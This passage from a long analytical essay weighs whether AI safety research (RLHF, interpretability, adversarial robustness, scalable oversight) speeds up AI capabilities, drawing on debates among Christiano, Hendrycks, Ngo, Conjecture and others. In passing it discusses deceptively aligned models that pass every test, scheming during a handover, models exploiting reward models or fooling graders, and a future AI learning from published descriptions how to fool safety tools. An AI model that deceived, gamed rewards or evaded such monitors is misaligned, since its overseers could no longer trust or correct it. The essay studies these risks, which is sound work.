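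Hendrycks answered that a more valuable product is not necessarily a more capable one. Research on adversarial robustness, for example, had tended to lower ImageNet accuracy. He conceded that companies are more likely to deploy systems they regard as safe, and that this could make dangers arrive sooner, but he considered the effect very small compared with that of working on capabilities directly. He also thought the objection would rule out too much, because even public warnings about AI might attract investment.

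Much of the dispute is about what counts as spillover. Measurements support Hendrycks if spillover means a rise in general capability, at least for robustness in image models. But if it includes faster deployment, Christiano is right that a method can have spillover without changing a model's accuracy. Neither of them measured how much sooner any company released a product because of safety research, so their exchange doesn't settle whether this effect is as small as Hendrycks believes. Christiano's position is consistent with an interview in which he accepted a "tight linkage" between getting AI to do what people want and making it more capable (*Kohli episode discussion in 80K's Christiano interview*).

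Hendrycks and Christiano were partly talking about different things when they discussed honesty. A model that confidently states a falsehood may believe it, in which case it is honest by Hendrycks's definition, and the problem is its accuracy or calibration. But Hendrycks counts calibration as a safety goal, and a model that says when it is unsure is much easier to sell to a bank or a hospital than one that doesn't. Christiano's objection therefore still holds when truthfulness is divided into honesty, accuracy and calibration, although it applies mainly to calibration.

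Hendrycks also accepts that his list could change. If adversarial robustness became the best way to raise accuracy, he expects capabilities researchers would rush into the field, and he thinks safety researchers should then work on something else. A field's low spillover may therefore not last, and researchers would need to check it again as models and markets change.

### Ngo's two criteria

In *Defining alignment research*, Ngo doubts that anyone can sort research by its effects, because discoveries are hard to predict and alignment researchers disagree about which effects are good. Those who consider alignment very hard tend to regard most existing work as useless or harmful. He also thinks that most machine-learning research is neither alignment nor capabilities research, because it improves performance on some narrow task and is unlikely to affect much else. He therefore recommends judging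 research by two traits, a focus on worst-case behaviour and a scientific approach to what goes on inside a model.

Ngo explains the first trait by comparison with computer security. Security takes different skills from ordinary programming and usually suffers unless some team makes it a priority, though ideally every software engineer would build secure programs from the start. He expects something similar in AI, where developers are under pressure to accept rare disasters in exchange for better average performance. Work on the rare cases is therefore less likely to happen by itself, and less likely to improve the average performance that developers compete on.

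But rare misbehaviour is hard to study. Researchers can search for it by attacking a model, but Ngo notes that they will find only what their attacker is clever enough to provoke. A team looking for subtler failures therefore has a reason to build a more capable attacker, which could bring back some of the spillover into capabilities.

The second trait concerns what researchers try to explain. Ngo compares machine learning today to psychology in the 1950s, when behaviourists such as B. F. Skinner held that science could describe only what people and animals do, not what happens in their minds. The linguist Noam Chomsky objected that patterns of stimulus and response could not explain how people understand sentences they have never heard. Psychologists eventually studied both behaviour and thought. Ngo wants AI researchers to do the same, because a model's behaviour does not reveal its motives.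 A deceptively aligned system could pass every test, a possibility that safety researchers have to consider but that people trying to raise test scores can often ignore.

Ngo combines the two traits in a grid and gives an example of each combination. He defines capabilities research as work near the top-left corner and alignment research as work near the bottom-right.

| | Average case | Pessimistic case | Worst case |
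|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering | Scaling (larger models, more data) | RLHF | Adversarial robustness |
| Science of behaviour | Study of how training procedures perform | Scalable oversight | AI control (preventing harm even from a model that is trying to cause it) |
| Science of cognition | Finding human concepts inside a model | Tracing a model's computations in detail | Agent foundations (the theory of idealised reasoners) |

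The grid shows what alignment needs better than it shows which research has little spillover into capabilities. Agent foundations is in the alignment corner, yet MIRI kept that work secret for fear of advancing capabilities. Soares's prediction that researchers who come to understand AI systems will find waste before they find wrong aims also concerns the bottom row. Of the two traits, the focus on worst cases seems more likely to reduce spillover.

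One reviewer of Ngo's essay defends the interest in cognition on different grounds. The reviewer says good research should explain underlying mechanisms, rather than only note that changing a setting improves performance. It should also be precise, yield methods that work without a chance to learn from failure, and study people as well as machines, since people are often confused about what they want. The reviewer admits that most of these qualities help capabilities too, but argues that shallow, trial-and-error research is often enough to make AI more capable and unlikely to be enough to align it. Avoiding deep research for fear of spillover would therefore hold back alignment more than capabilities.

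The reviewer once had a further test, that researchers should leave until last the parts of a theory that let people build dangerous systems. That order would limit the harm from spillover even if some occurred, but the reviewer now thinks there may be too little time to follow it. Later posts in this debate have continued to link to Ngo's essay, as recently as February 2026.

Another commenter would define alignment research as work done mainly to make AI aligned. The commenter argued that people usually state their motives, whereas the long-run effects of a project are hard to foresee. Ngo replied that many interpretability researchers simply want to know how neural networks work, and that some people who build frontier models do so to study their safety. He also feared that funders who looked at motives would reward applicants for saying the right things. The commenter agreed that funders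 should judge the proposal, and said the definition was meant as advice to researchers about what to aim for.

That may be useful advice, since someone looking for ways to prevent deception will notice opportunities that someone trying to raise test scores will miss. But it does not help predict spillover, because a company can use a published method without sharing its inventor's motives.

### Whether the separable work is also broad

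Hendrycks and Mazeika do not accept that research must be narrow to avoid spillover. If it had to be, the argument from breadth would still hold despite everything Hendrycks and Ngo propose. Hendrycks and Mazeika consider a problem more important if it affects many of the ways AI could cause a catastrophe, and they regard anomaly detection as an example. They write that it can help reveal when a system is gaming a badly chosen goal, when someone is using AI for weapons research, and when a model has developed unexpected abilities, and that it might in future help detect deception. In the Alignment Newsletter, Hendrycks called it indispensable for reducing risks as different as engineered microorganisms and deceptive AI.

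Some of these dangers come from people and are not alignment failures. A model that helps its user design a weapon may be doing what the user intends. Gaming a goal and deceiving developers are alignment failures, so the technique would still be somewhat broad if it worked against both.

However, the evidence for low spillover and the evidence for breadth come from different versions of the technique. The plot concerns models that pick out unfamiliar photographs, which is a narrow task. The claim of breadth depends on a future detector that could recognise deception by a capable AI system, and that detector might need a much richer model of what the system is doing and why. The photograph results therefore don't show that building it would leave capabilities unchanged.

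Adversarial robustness presents a similar difficulty. Defending against doctored pictures is a narrow use of it, and has tended to reduce accuracy. It would apply much more broadly if researchers could make an AI overseer that other systems could not fool, because many safety plans rely on one AI checking another. But companies also use AI graders to train more capable models, and a model that learns to fool its grader stops improving at the task. A grader that was hard to fool would therefore be useful for capabilities as well as safety.

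Researchers can also accept that each technique is narrow and combine several, such as debate and representation engineering. Hendrycks and Mazeika recommend such layers of defence, but the layers have to fail in different circumstances. If a deceptive model could recognise and evade all of them in the same way, more layers would add little protection, and researchers might need the general understanding they had hoped to do without.

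## The case that the overlap is real but worth accepting

Sometimes researchers cannot avoid spillover by choosing a different problem, and they have to decide whether the work is worth doing anyway. Christiano thinks RLHF was worth doing. He sees training on human judgements, perhaps with help from other AI systems, as the simplest plausible way to align an AI. He expected simple versions to have problems, because people misjudge consequences and a system could behave well until it was able to do irreversible harm. But before 2017, most machine-learning researchers he talked to thought training on human judgements would be too expensive to be practical, so they had little interest in these deeper problems. He worked on RLHF partly to get people started on them.

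Several more ambitious proposals, including debate, also train a model on the judgements of an expensive overseer, so they need the same machinery. Christiano adds that researchers learn a lot from turning a theory into a working system. He warns that they could have serious trouble putting later alignment methods into practice if they avoided every problem whose solution made AI more useful.

### A small part of total progress

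Christiano expects the capability gains from safety research to be a small part of all progress in AI. Safety researchers are a small share of the field, they are not trying to speed it up, and each extra person adds less to a crowded field. As an invented example, if safety researchers were 3% of the field and each contributed a tenth as much to capabilities as other researchers, they would account for about 0.3% of progress, or about 11 days' worth over ten years.

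A particular case can differ greatly from an average like this, and Christiano accepts that the details of such a case could change the conclusion. Critics most often cite RLHF, and estimates of its effect differ widely. A few researchers at a leading company may also have influence far out of proportion to their number.

In *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* (2023), the AI safety company Conjecture replied that small gains matter more when they come early. It argued that progress looks exponential while a research direction is new, so a slight push at the start makes a large difference in capability later and could bring dangerous AI significantly sooner.

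A small one-off gain in capability brings later milestones forward only slightly. If capability grows exponentially at a rate g, a one-off gain of a fraction b brings every later milestone forward by ln(1 + b)/g. With capability doubling every year, a 1% gain brings a milestone forward by about five days, whether it is two years away or ten. A lasting increase in the growth rate matters more because the time saved keeps growing. If capability doubled 1% more often, ten doublings would take 36 days less than ten years. Conjecture's argument is therefore strongest against research that attracts money or talent to the field, because these can raise the growth rate.

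Conjecture also warns that if every alignment researcher excused a small acceleration, the total would quickly become large. This is a good answer to someone who considers only their own project, but a weaker one to Christiano, whose claim already covers all safety research combined.

### If others would have done it anyway

Christiano also argues that somebody would eventually have developed RLHF. In early 2023 he thought that training a model to imitate good answers worked nearly as well, and that companies would turn to RLHF as it became more valuable to them. If so, the early research only made RLHF arrive sooner.

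Conjecture objects that markets become efficient only when well-informed people compete hard. Few researchers worked at the frontier of machine learning, and before ChatGPT they faced little market pressure, so an idea that seemed obvious to one of them could go unused for years. Conjecture gives the example of step-by-step reasoning, which for a few years was little known outside a small circle around AI Dungeon, a text-adventure game built on a language model. Companies began to build the trick into training only after it became public.

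Replaceability reduces the safety benefit as well as the spillover. If companies would have developed a technique two years later, safety researchers who develop it now bring forward both its commercial and its safety uses by only two years, so the ratio of safety gain to spillover stays the same. The ratio improves only if the safety use would have arrived later than the commercial one. For example, companies might find the commercial use within six months while nobody else studies the safety use for three years. The argument therefore favours research with a safety use that companies would neglect.

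Christiano answers that starting on RLHF early let researchers start early on the work that followed. He concedes that this helped less than he had hoped. He expected debate and similar methods to show interesting results on fairly small language models, but he underestimated the necessary size by a factor of about 100. Most of the follow-up work did not do well even on GPT-3, OpenAI's large model of 2020. He thinks the most compelling argument against the work's impact is that researchers could have waited for others to develop RLHF and spent the time on methods better suited to small models.

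He also doubts that the delay would have been worth much. If nobody makes models useful, people underestimate them, and progress is faster and more abrupt once they find out. Researchers call this untapped capability an overhang. Christiano expects most of the valuable safety work to happen when systems are close to the dangerous level, because researchers can then observe realistic deception and cheating. He would therefore give up some time now for slower progress later, and he thinks these effects cancel most of the benefit of avoiding RLHF.

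Conjecture replies that using up an overhang is just another way of discovering capabilities sooner, and that nobody has a theory of which capabilities are safe in which models. The history of step-by-step reasoning fits both accounts. Obscurity delayed the gain, as Conjecture says, and the gain then came quickly, as Christiano would expect. That history doesn't show how much of the delay remained after progress caught up.

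### Safety methods that companies want

A safety method does little good if developers leave it out, which they may do because of the safety tax, also called the alignment tax. The online reference entry *Alignment Tax* includes lost performance, developers' time and extra computing power in this tax. With no tax, a developer has no reason to deploy the unaligned version. Another entry, *Alignment tax*, credits Christiano with distinguishing two responses. People can try to get developers to accept the tax, for example by persuading companies or helping them coordinate, or they can do research that lowers it.

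*The case for a negative alignment tax* (2024) goes further and recommends looking for techniques that make a system more capable by making it safer, because companies would adopt them out of self-interest. Its main example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which makes models less toxic and is now standard even at companies with little interest in alignment. The essay also quotes a 2022 study in which Anthropic found that RLHF improved its large models but made those with fewer than about 10 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) somewhat less capable.

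The idea has support among people who work on alignment. In a survey of more than 100 grant-funded alignment researchers, about 70% rejected the view that research should not be done if it has some chance of advancing capabilities, and about 65% rejected the view that advancing capabilities and doing alignment research are mutually exclusive goals. Respondents also expected their colleagues to be more hostile to advancing capabilities than the answers showed.

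Whether the tax is really negative depends on what the model is compared with. RLHF makes a model far more useful than one without it, but a company could also use RLHF to maximize helpfulness and ignore harm. One commenter on the essay expects that version to be more capable still, because it would never refuse a request. If so, training for harmlessness still makes a model less capable, and a company that doesn't care about harm has a reason to leave it out. Another commenter notes that alignment research could make AI more useful on average while the easiest dangerous system remained easier to build than the easiest safe one.

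AE Studio's *Alignment can be the “Military-Grade Engineering” of AI* compares alignment to the F-16 fighter. Military leaders at first scorned the F-16's advocates, who wanted a light aircraft. The comparison shows that a constraint can turn out to be an advantage, but it falls short of showing that alignment is one.

Commercial value may also distort which safety research gets done. Some critics compare interpretability to the Apollo programme, which used much the same technology as missiles aimed at Soviet cities, and suspect that companies favour safety work that helps them build products. The comparison is loose, because less than half of Apollo's budget went on launch vehicles and NASA tended to adapt rockets that the military already had. Other researchers say interpretability is popular because it offers well-defined projects with quick feedback. It also teaches skills that lead to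 well-paid engineering jobs. If profit or career prospects steer these choices, the safety research that gets done will probably have more spillover than the average project worth doing.

Research that helps a model meet a company's safety standard brings the model's release forward, and that standard may be too low because the company would suffer only part of the harm from a catastrophe. If the company accepts a 5% risk of catastrophe, research that lowers the risk from 10% to 4% leads it to release a model it would otherwise have withheld, which raises the public's risk from that model from zero to 4%. If the company would have released the model at 10%, the same research lowers the public's risk by 6 percentage points.

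Whether the overlap is worth accepting also depends on how systems fail. Research might fix the faults people notice in weak models but leave one that appears only in strong models, so that companies gain confidence just before it becomes dangerous. Partial progress is worth more if a partly aligned system does less harm than an unaligned one.

Christiano thinks it is unwise to slow AI by leaving it bad at doing what people want. He compares this to opposing improvements to the tax code so that taxes stay painful and voters resist new ones. This might work for someone who only wants lower taxes, but it would probably make the remaining taxes more harmful. Similarly, keeping models hard to control could delay AI a little but leave everyone with worse models.

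### The defender's advantage

Hobbhahn accepts that interpretability is dual-use but argues, in *The Defender’s Advantage of Interpretability*, that it helps alignment much more than capabilities if people use it correctly. He takes the idea from biosecurity. A researcher who makes a virus more dangerous in order to study defences certainly creates a threat but may not produce a vaccine. Even if the vaccine works, a small change to the virus may defeat it. A vaccine against a whole family of viruses requires no such experiment and gives an attacker little help, so a broader defence can be safer to develop than a narrow one.

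He thinks interpretability resembles the broad vaccine in several ways. Someone who finds signs of danger inside a model can act at once, for instance by switching it off, while someone who wants a better model still has to work out how to improve it. Researchers can study existing models without building more capable ones, and they can look for trouble during training, before deployment. His argument again relies on alignment needing understanding more than capabilities research does, since capabilities researchers can try things and keep whatever raises the score.

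His argument about understanding works best if that understanding is fairly complete. Partially understanding a model might be enough to make it faster but not to rule out deception, and Soares expects the gains in speed to come first. Acting at once also depends on a company being willing to switch off a valuable model because of what a researcher found inside it.

Hobbhahn qualifies his claim, because he thinks general methods have a clearer defender's advantage than the close study of one phenomenon. This is nearly the reverse of the argument from breadth. As an example of the risk, he says somebody might use Nanda's analysis of grokking to make models learn faster. In grokking, a network that has memorised its training examples learns the underlying rule after much more training. Nanda replied that the work used toy models far from the frontier, and that any effect on capabilities would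 be indirect and extremely hard to predict. Both thought the benefits outweighed this risk.

Hobbhahn expects the advantage to disappear when researchers understand a system well enough to improve it but not well enough to know why it improved. He considers scaling laws, the formulas that predict how a model's performance rises with its size, data and computing power, an example of this. He recommends keeping riskier results private, and a commenter adds another reason to do so. If a future AI is trained on the internet, its training data would include descriptions of any published tool, and it might learn from them how to fool the tool. Publication could therefore reduce the safety gain as well as increase the spillover.

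### Speeding up the skills that safety research needs

In Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* (2026), Ryan Greenblatt and Julian Stastny propose deliberately speeding up the abilities that matter most for safety work, rather than just tolerating capability gains as a side effect. They have in mind a handover in which AI systems do virtually all the work of building safer successors, managing other risks and deciding strategy. They would rather slow down and take more time over safety, but they think a rushed handover may be the best option if that isn't possible.

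They want the handover to happen near the lowest level of capability at which it can work, because more capable systems are harder to oversee and more likely to scheme against people. The abilities most likely to delay the handover include sound judgement where feedback is poor, research on messy conceptual problems, and strategic decision-making. If these lag behind other abilities, people will have to wait for AI that is more dangerous in other ways.

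The proposal concerns the interval between when AI can fully automate safety work and when it reaches more dangerous milestones. If, for example, a project moved the first date from 36 months away to 30, and the second from 40 to 38, the interval would double from four months to eight. The danger would arrive two months sooner, so people drafting laws would have two months less. But if AI systems worked 30 times as fast as people, which Greenblatt and Stastny consider possible, the four extra months would be worth ten years of human work.

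Greenblatt and Stastny admit that some general acceleration might be unavoidable, but they do not favour every ability that would help. They think making AI more useful across the board is rarely a good use of effort, because it would clearly speed up progress. They also advise against early work on getting thousands of AI copies to cooperate on a project for months. A handover would need that ability, but it would also help capabilities research. They prefer to work on abilities that companies neglect. They expect companies to succeed in making models follow instructions on short, easily checked tasks, but they see little short-term profit in giving AI good judgement on questions where feedback is very poor.

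Conjecture's demand for a higher standard of evidence applies most clearly to plans like this, because they are meant to make AI more capable. Conjecture wants an overwhelming case before anyone pursues such gains, since they already bring money and prestige, and one group can pursue them without anyone else's consent. Greenblatt and Stastny do not offer such a case. They write that nobody really knows how capable and aligned AI would need to be for a handover to go well.

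A related proposal, in Wei Dai's *Increasing AI Strategic Competence as a Safety Approach* (2026), is to make AI better at strategy. An AI with better strategic judgement might realise that letting AI systems improve themselves is too dangerous while they remain poor at alignment, philosophy or strategy. It could then advise people on how to bring about a pause, or help them do so. Dai had earlier hoped to make AI better at philosophy, but now thinks that may be too hard. Strategy has a clearer goal and builds on simpler kinds of planning that are easier to train.

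Dai prefers this to having AI systems refuse to work on capabilities, because companies would treat refusal as a fault and could probably train it out. The plan requires AI systems that are already aligned at roughly human level. Dai warns that if they are not, being better at strategy would make it easier for them to take over.

Some commenters expect strategic skill to improve along with general capability anyway, which would leave little for a special project to add. Another pointed out that many people already understand why building superintelligence now is a bad idea but lack the power to coordinate the world. AI advisers might have more influence, but the companies with the most computing power would also have the best advisers, and could use them to argue against a pause.

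### Whether trust is the bottleneck

Critics of these plans also argue that a lack of trust, rather than a lack of skill, will delay a handover. AIs may become more skilled anyway as models grow and companies train them to do research, but developers do not yet have a reliable way to prevent flattery and dishonesty. On this view, working directly on alignment would do at least as much to make a handover possible as improving AIs' research skills, with less spillover into capabilities.

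Greenblatt and Stastny accept part of this. Their plan assumes that somebody deals with scheming separately, and they don't expect short-term commercial pressure to help, because customers would not notice scheming. On the default path, they think somewhat more of the risk comes from AI systems that are not wise, competent or aligned enough for the job than from scheming. For a careful developer with months to spare, they think most of the remaining risk comes from scheming. If they are right, better AI judgement would remove a larger share of the risk at careless companies, which are also the least likely to use it for safety.

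Even a skilled and honest AI would need a company willing to listen. Greenblatt and Stastny worry that a company might ignore advice to slow down, or train its AI not to mention the company's recklessness. Dai's plan is especially vulnerable, because an AI that recognised the danger of self-improvement could do little good unless people acted on its warning.

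## What past research shows about spillover into capabilities

The arguments so far rest largely on predictions and invented figures, but some safety research is now old enough that we can check how it affected capabilities. If breadth is a good sign of spillover, techniques that help with many alignment failures should have raised capabilities more than those that help with only a few. The comparison also depends on what companies would have done without the research, because some of the gains would have come anyway.

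### A small model that people preferred to a large one

Critics cite RLHF most often. OpenAI applied it to GPT-3 because the model often ignored instructions, made up facts or wrote toxic text. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes how OpenAI turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT. The researchers first trained GPT-3 to imitate good answers people had written, using about 13,000 prompts. Contractors then ranked the model's answers to about 33,000 prompts, and the researchers trained a second network, the reward model, to predict which answers the contractors would prefer. Finally, the researchers used reinforcement learning to train the language model to write answers that the reward model scored highly.

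The contractors preferred answers from an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to answers from the original GPT-3, which has 175 billion. OpenAI's additional training had made the model more helpful than a hundredfold increase in size would have. When both models had 175 billion parameters, the contractors chose InstructGPT 85% of the time, or 71% when GPT-3 received a prompt with examples that helped it follow instructions. Training the final version of the large InstructGPT model took 60 petaflop/s-days of computing (a petaflop/s-day is a quadrillion calculations a second for a day), less than 2% of the 3,640 used to train GPT-3.

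The safety gains were uneven. On tasks where the answer should contain only information from the prompt, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. It produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3 when prompted to be respectful, but it was no less biased. It also followed harmful instructions, and when researchers told it to be as biased as possible, it wrote more toxic text than GPT-3 did.

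How large the capability gain was depends on what counts as a gain. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) describes the training much as Altman did, as a way to "unlock" abilities that GPT-3 already had. Exam results in the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) support this description. GPT-4 averaged 73.7% on multiple-choice exams before RLHF and 74.0% afterwards, though its score rose by almost 12 points on a chemistry exam and fell by about 5 on SAT mathematics.

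Multiple-choice exams don't measure most of what RLHF changed, because they barely test whether a model can carry out a request. InstructGPT was a large advance in general capabilities by Hendrycks's definition, which includes helpfulness and following clear instructions. *InstructGPT, and the arrival of RLHF* recommended the work at the time even to people who cared only about capabilities, because InstructGPT achieved equal performance with about a hundredth of the parameters. *Safetywashing* (2024) later found that models' scores for satisfying human preferences closely follow their general capability.

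RLHF was not a broad technique, however. Dung and Mai judged that it would work under only one of their six difficult conditions. If they are roughly right, the best-known example of spillover came from a technique that does not address most alignment failures.

### How much time ChatGPT cost

OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot trained with RLHF, in November 2022. Analysts at the bank UBS estimated that it had 100 million monthly users two months later, and said they couldn't recall a consumer internet app growing faster. In the comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, argued with Christiano about how much ChatGPT had sped up AI and how much of that effect came from RLHF.

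Habryka guessed that ChatGPT had the same effect as about $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities, because it set off a race between Google and Microsoft and raised OpenAI's value. He put total AI investment in 2023 at $200–500 billion. He thought this total could vary by about half from year to year, and that the success or failure of particular products accounted for about half of that variation, or $50–125 billion. His $10 billion guess is 8–20% of that amount, which he thought was a reasonable share for the most successful AI product so far.

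Christiano first called the $10 billion figure unreasonable. He argued that if one gave this much credit to every important product, company and management decision, the effects would add up to far more than the actual variation in investment. Once he saw how broadly Habryka was defining AI investment, he was willing to accept an increase of 2–5%. But they still disagreed about how much sooner the money would bring artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can match people at most intellectual work.

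| Question | Habryka | Christiano |
|---|---|---|
| Why did ChatGPT succeed? | RLHF explains at least half of its impact | It was easy to use, and people had not noticed how much models had improved since GPT-3 |
| Would imitating good conversations have worked as well? | No, it would have been harder to control what the model said | Yes, the effect would have been very similar |
| Would the excitement have come anyway? | Much of it depended on ChatGPT | Yes, probably by the release of GPT-4 |
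| How much did the extra money speed up AGI? | 3–5 times as much as average AI investment | About as much as average AI investment |
| How much later would AGI arrive if OpenAI had not released ChatGPT? | 8–16 weeks | 1–4 weeks |

Christiano's and Habryka's estimates differ mostly because they made different assumptions about where new investment would go. Christiano estimated that raising total investment by 2–5% would bring AGI forward by one or two weeks, or by less than a week if the increase lasted only a year. Habryka expected more of the new money to go directly into building AGI, so he used a factor of three to five, though he said he was very unsure of it. Multiplying one to two weeks by this factor gives 3–10 weeks, which overlaps with Habryka's final range. He also allowed for a small chance that ChatGPT had greatly intensified the race between companies.

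Both ranges describe the effect of releasing ChatGPT, and RLHF accounts for only part of each. By Habryka's figures, RLHF accounts for at least half, or 4–8 weeks. If RLHF accounted for a tenth of the effect, a made-up share for illustration, its contribution would be less than three days by Christiano's figures.

The evidence about that share is mixed. In OpenAI's tests of InstructGPT, contractors preferred the RLHF model about 73% of the time over one trained only to imitate written answers. That is evidence against Christiano's view that imitation works nearly as well. But comparisons he had seen showed real but modest differences between two of OpenAI's 2022 models, one trained with RLHF and the other on answers that reviewers had rated highly. Other commenters warned that the two models might have differed in their underlying training data too.

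Average quality may be the wrong measure, since a company also needs a chatbot that won't embarrass it. In February 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which called itself Sydney, became hostile to some users. Habryka took this as a sign of what happens without RLHF, relying on another commenter's guess about how Microsoft had trained Sydney. Christiano thought Microsoft had simply trained it badly, pointing out that Sydney often repeated itself and that some earlier models without RLHF did not.

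Christiano separately estimated the effect of his own work from 2017 to 2020, on both RLHF and early language models. He guessed that it sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent over those years and brought powerful AI forward by a few days (0.3% of four years is about four days). ChatGPT could still have had a much larger effect, since it also depended on many other people and on OpenAI's decision to release it. Christiano is less worried about safety researchers' work on RLHF than about the fact that people motivated by safety helped train large language models at all.

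A delay measured in weeks also leaves out some of what Habryka feared. He worried that ChatGPT had brought more companies into the race, and that regulation would be much harder with both Google and Microsoft committed to AI. Another commenter expected regulation to be easier, because large companies often support rules that burden smaller competitors more.

### From human ratings to reasoning models

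RLHF also influenced later training methods. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, learn largely by reinforcement learning on tasks with answers that a computer can check. *Tulu 3* (2024), which describes a family of open language models, named this approach "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards". The method keeps the objective of RLHF but replaces the reward model with a program that checks the answer. On a mathematics problem, for example, the language model earns a reward only if its answer is correct. This training improved the Tulu models' scores on school mathematics problems without making them worse at other tasks.

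One reason for the change was that a model can learn to get high scores for bad answers by exploiting mistakes in a reward model. A program that checks a sum is much harder to exploit. But *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) points out that the method is restricted to tasks like mathematics and coding, where answers are easy to check.

Training with verifiable rewards therefore did draw on RLHF, but RLHF was not its only possible source. *Tulu 3* also presents its method as a simpler form of earlier techniques that either trained a model on its own correct solutions to improve its reasoning or rewarded it for code that ran properly. Researchers could have developed verifiable rewards from either of these without human ratings, though perhaps later.

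Scalable oversight seems a more obvious precursor, because some of it was about reasoning from the start. In step-by-step supervision, people judge each step of a solution as well as the final answer. Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI tested this in *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), using a reward model to choose the best of many attempted solutions to each mathematics problem. A reward model trained on judgements of individual steps chose a correct solution 78% of the time, compared with 72% for one trained only on final answers. They considered step-by-step supervision a safety gain too, because it rewards reasoning that people have approved and makes a model less likely to reach the right answer through bad reasoning.

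The best-documented early reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1, did not rely on step-by-step supervision, although that result had suggested it would be central to such models. The Chinese company DeepSeek published its training method in 2025 and listed step-by-step reward models among its unsuccessful attempts. Its researchers found it hard to define a single step and to judge whether a step was correct, and the model could learn to exploit the reward model. Rewarding correct final answers worked better. OpenAI disclosed much less about how it trained its first reasoning model, o1, so public information doesn't rule out a larger role for step-by-step supervision in that model.

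The contribution of AI critics to capabilities is also hard to trace. Critics have found errors in ChatGPT's training data, which is an ordinary part of building better models. Some of the checkers used to train models to reason are also AI models, including ones that decide whether two mathematical expressions are equivalent. But that is far easier than finding a subtle flaw in work that people can't check, which is what scalable oversight researchers want critics to do.

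### Interpretability and the design of new networks

In an online debate about whether safety and capabilities research can be kept apart, one participant claimed that work on understanding models had "pretty much zero capabilities externalities" and asked for a single major advance that had depended on it. Another pointed to Hyena, a 2023 neural network design that cites research on induction heads.

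Induction heads work in pairs. The first head records which word came before each word. If a text contains "Mrs Okafor" and later "Mrs", the second head uses this record to find "Okafor" and predict it. Researchers at Anthropic linked these heads to a model's ability to learn from examples in its prompt. *Revisiting associative recall in modern recurrent models* (2025) recounts that this ability improves suddenly during training, at about the time the heads form.

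The discovery helped people trying to replace the Transformer, the standard design for language models. A Transformer uses attention, which compares every word with every other word, so doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the computation. State space models need less computation because they read a text in order and keep a running summary, but they were worse at language. In *Hungry Hungry Hippos*, Fu, Dao and colleagues (2022) looked for the reason by testing small networks on two artificial tasks from the research on induction heads. In the first, the network had to recall which symbol had followed a special marker. In the second, called associative recall, it had to learn several pairs of symbols and complete one of them.

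The existing state space models did badly, and their mistakes suggested that they could not remember a word that follows a particular event or compare words across a text. Fu and colleagues designed a new layer, H3, to do both. They then trained larger networks on ordinary web text and measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts the next word better.

| Network | Induction task | Associative recall | Perplexity on web text |
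|---|---|---|---|
| S4D (state space model) | 35.6% | 86.0% | 24.9 |
| Gated State Spaces | 6.8% | 78.0% | 24.0 |
| H3 | 100% | 99.8% | 21.0 |
| Transformer | 100% | 100% | 20.6 |

H3 therefore closed most of the gap with the Transformer, and its design came directly from interpretability. Interpretability contributed less to the paper's most striking result, in which a hybrid of H3 and two attention layers reached a perplexity of 19.6, better than the Transformer. The older Gated State Spaces design reached 19.8 with the same two attention layers, so most of that improvement was available without H3.

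Hyena extended H3. Poli, Massaroli and colleagues (2023) write in *Hyena Hierarchy* that they chose their test tasks based on recent interpretability research and used them to identify three properties of attention that a more efficient design should keep. A Hyena model with 335 million parameters predicted text as well as a Transformer while using 20% less computing. Hyena's basic operation ran 100 times as fast as a highly optimised version of attention on texts of about 64,000 words or word fragments.

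These two papers show that interpretability research influenced the design of new networks, so the claim of zero spillover is wrong if taken literally. They don't show that it had a large effect on the most capable models. The largest H3 hybrid had 2.7 billion parameters, and Hyena's language results came from models with less than a billion. Three people worked on both papers, so the papers are closer to one example than two. Researchers also already had part of the test, associative recall, which *Zoology* (2023) traces in neural networks back to 1969.

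*Zoology* also describes using interpretability findings to design networks, which it calls "mechanistic design". The practice was still in use in 2026, when *Kernelized Linear Attention* tested another alternative to attention that needs less compute. One of that paper's three artificial tasks checks for induction over long distances. A discovery from safety research has thus become a routine test for new designs, and each use may help capabilities a little.

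### Interpretability as a way to train models

More recent work uses interpretability in training itself. Some of it relies on sparse autoencoders, which translate a model's internal activity into a long list of features, only a few of them active at once. If x is the activity, E(x) the list of features and D the step that rebuilds the activity from them, training minimises

‖x − D(E(x))‖² + α Σ|E(x)ᵢ|

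The first term penalises mistakes in the rebuilt activity, the second penalises using many features, and α sets the balance between them. Researchers have matched many of the resulting features to recognisable concepts, and safety researchers hope to use such features to find deception. *Follow the Features* (2026) and *Teach the Way It Thinks* (2026) instead use them to choose training data. *Follow the Features* aims to teach a model to follow instructions with less data, which a company could want even if it had no interest in safety.

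In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) at the interpretability company Goodfire went further and used a model's internal features as rewards. They wanted to stop Google's Gemma-3-12B from making up facts. They asked it thousands of questions on subjects such as biology and law, and a stronger model with web search labelled the claims in its answers as supported or invented. They then trained probes, small classifiers that read Gemma's internal activity, to predict these labels. When a probe flagged a claim, Gemma had to keep, withdraw or correct it, and other probes scored the withdrawals and corrections. The team used those scores as rewards in reinforcement learning.

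The full system made up facts 58% less often than the original model and did about as well on standard benchmarks, which looks like a safety gain without spillover. Only part of that gain came from training Gemma. Of the 58% reduction, 35 points came from inserting corrections into the answer as Gemma wrote it, which made later mistakes less likely. Another 13 came from the corrections themselves, and 10 came from Gemma making fewer mistakes in the first place.

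The effect on future capabilities could be larger than those benchmark scores suggest. Each reward from the probes cost about a ninetieth as much as one from the stronger model with web search. Prasad and colleagues present the method as a general way to train models on open-ended tasks, which verifiable rewards cannot handle. If probes worked equally well for scientific judgement, for example, they would remove one of the main limits on current reasoning models. So far the evidence covers only one kind of failure in one fairly small model.

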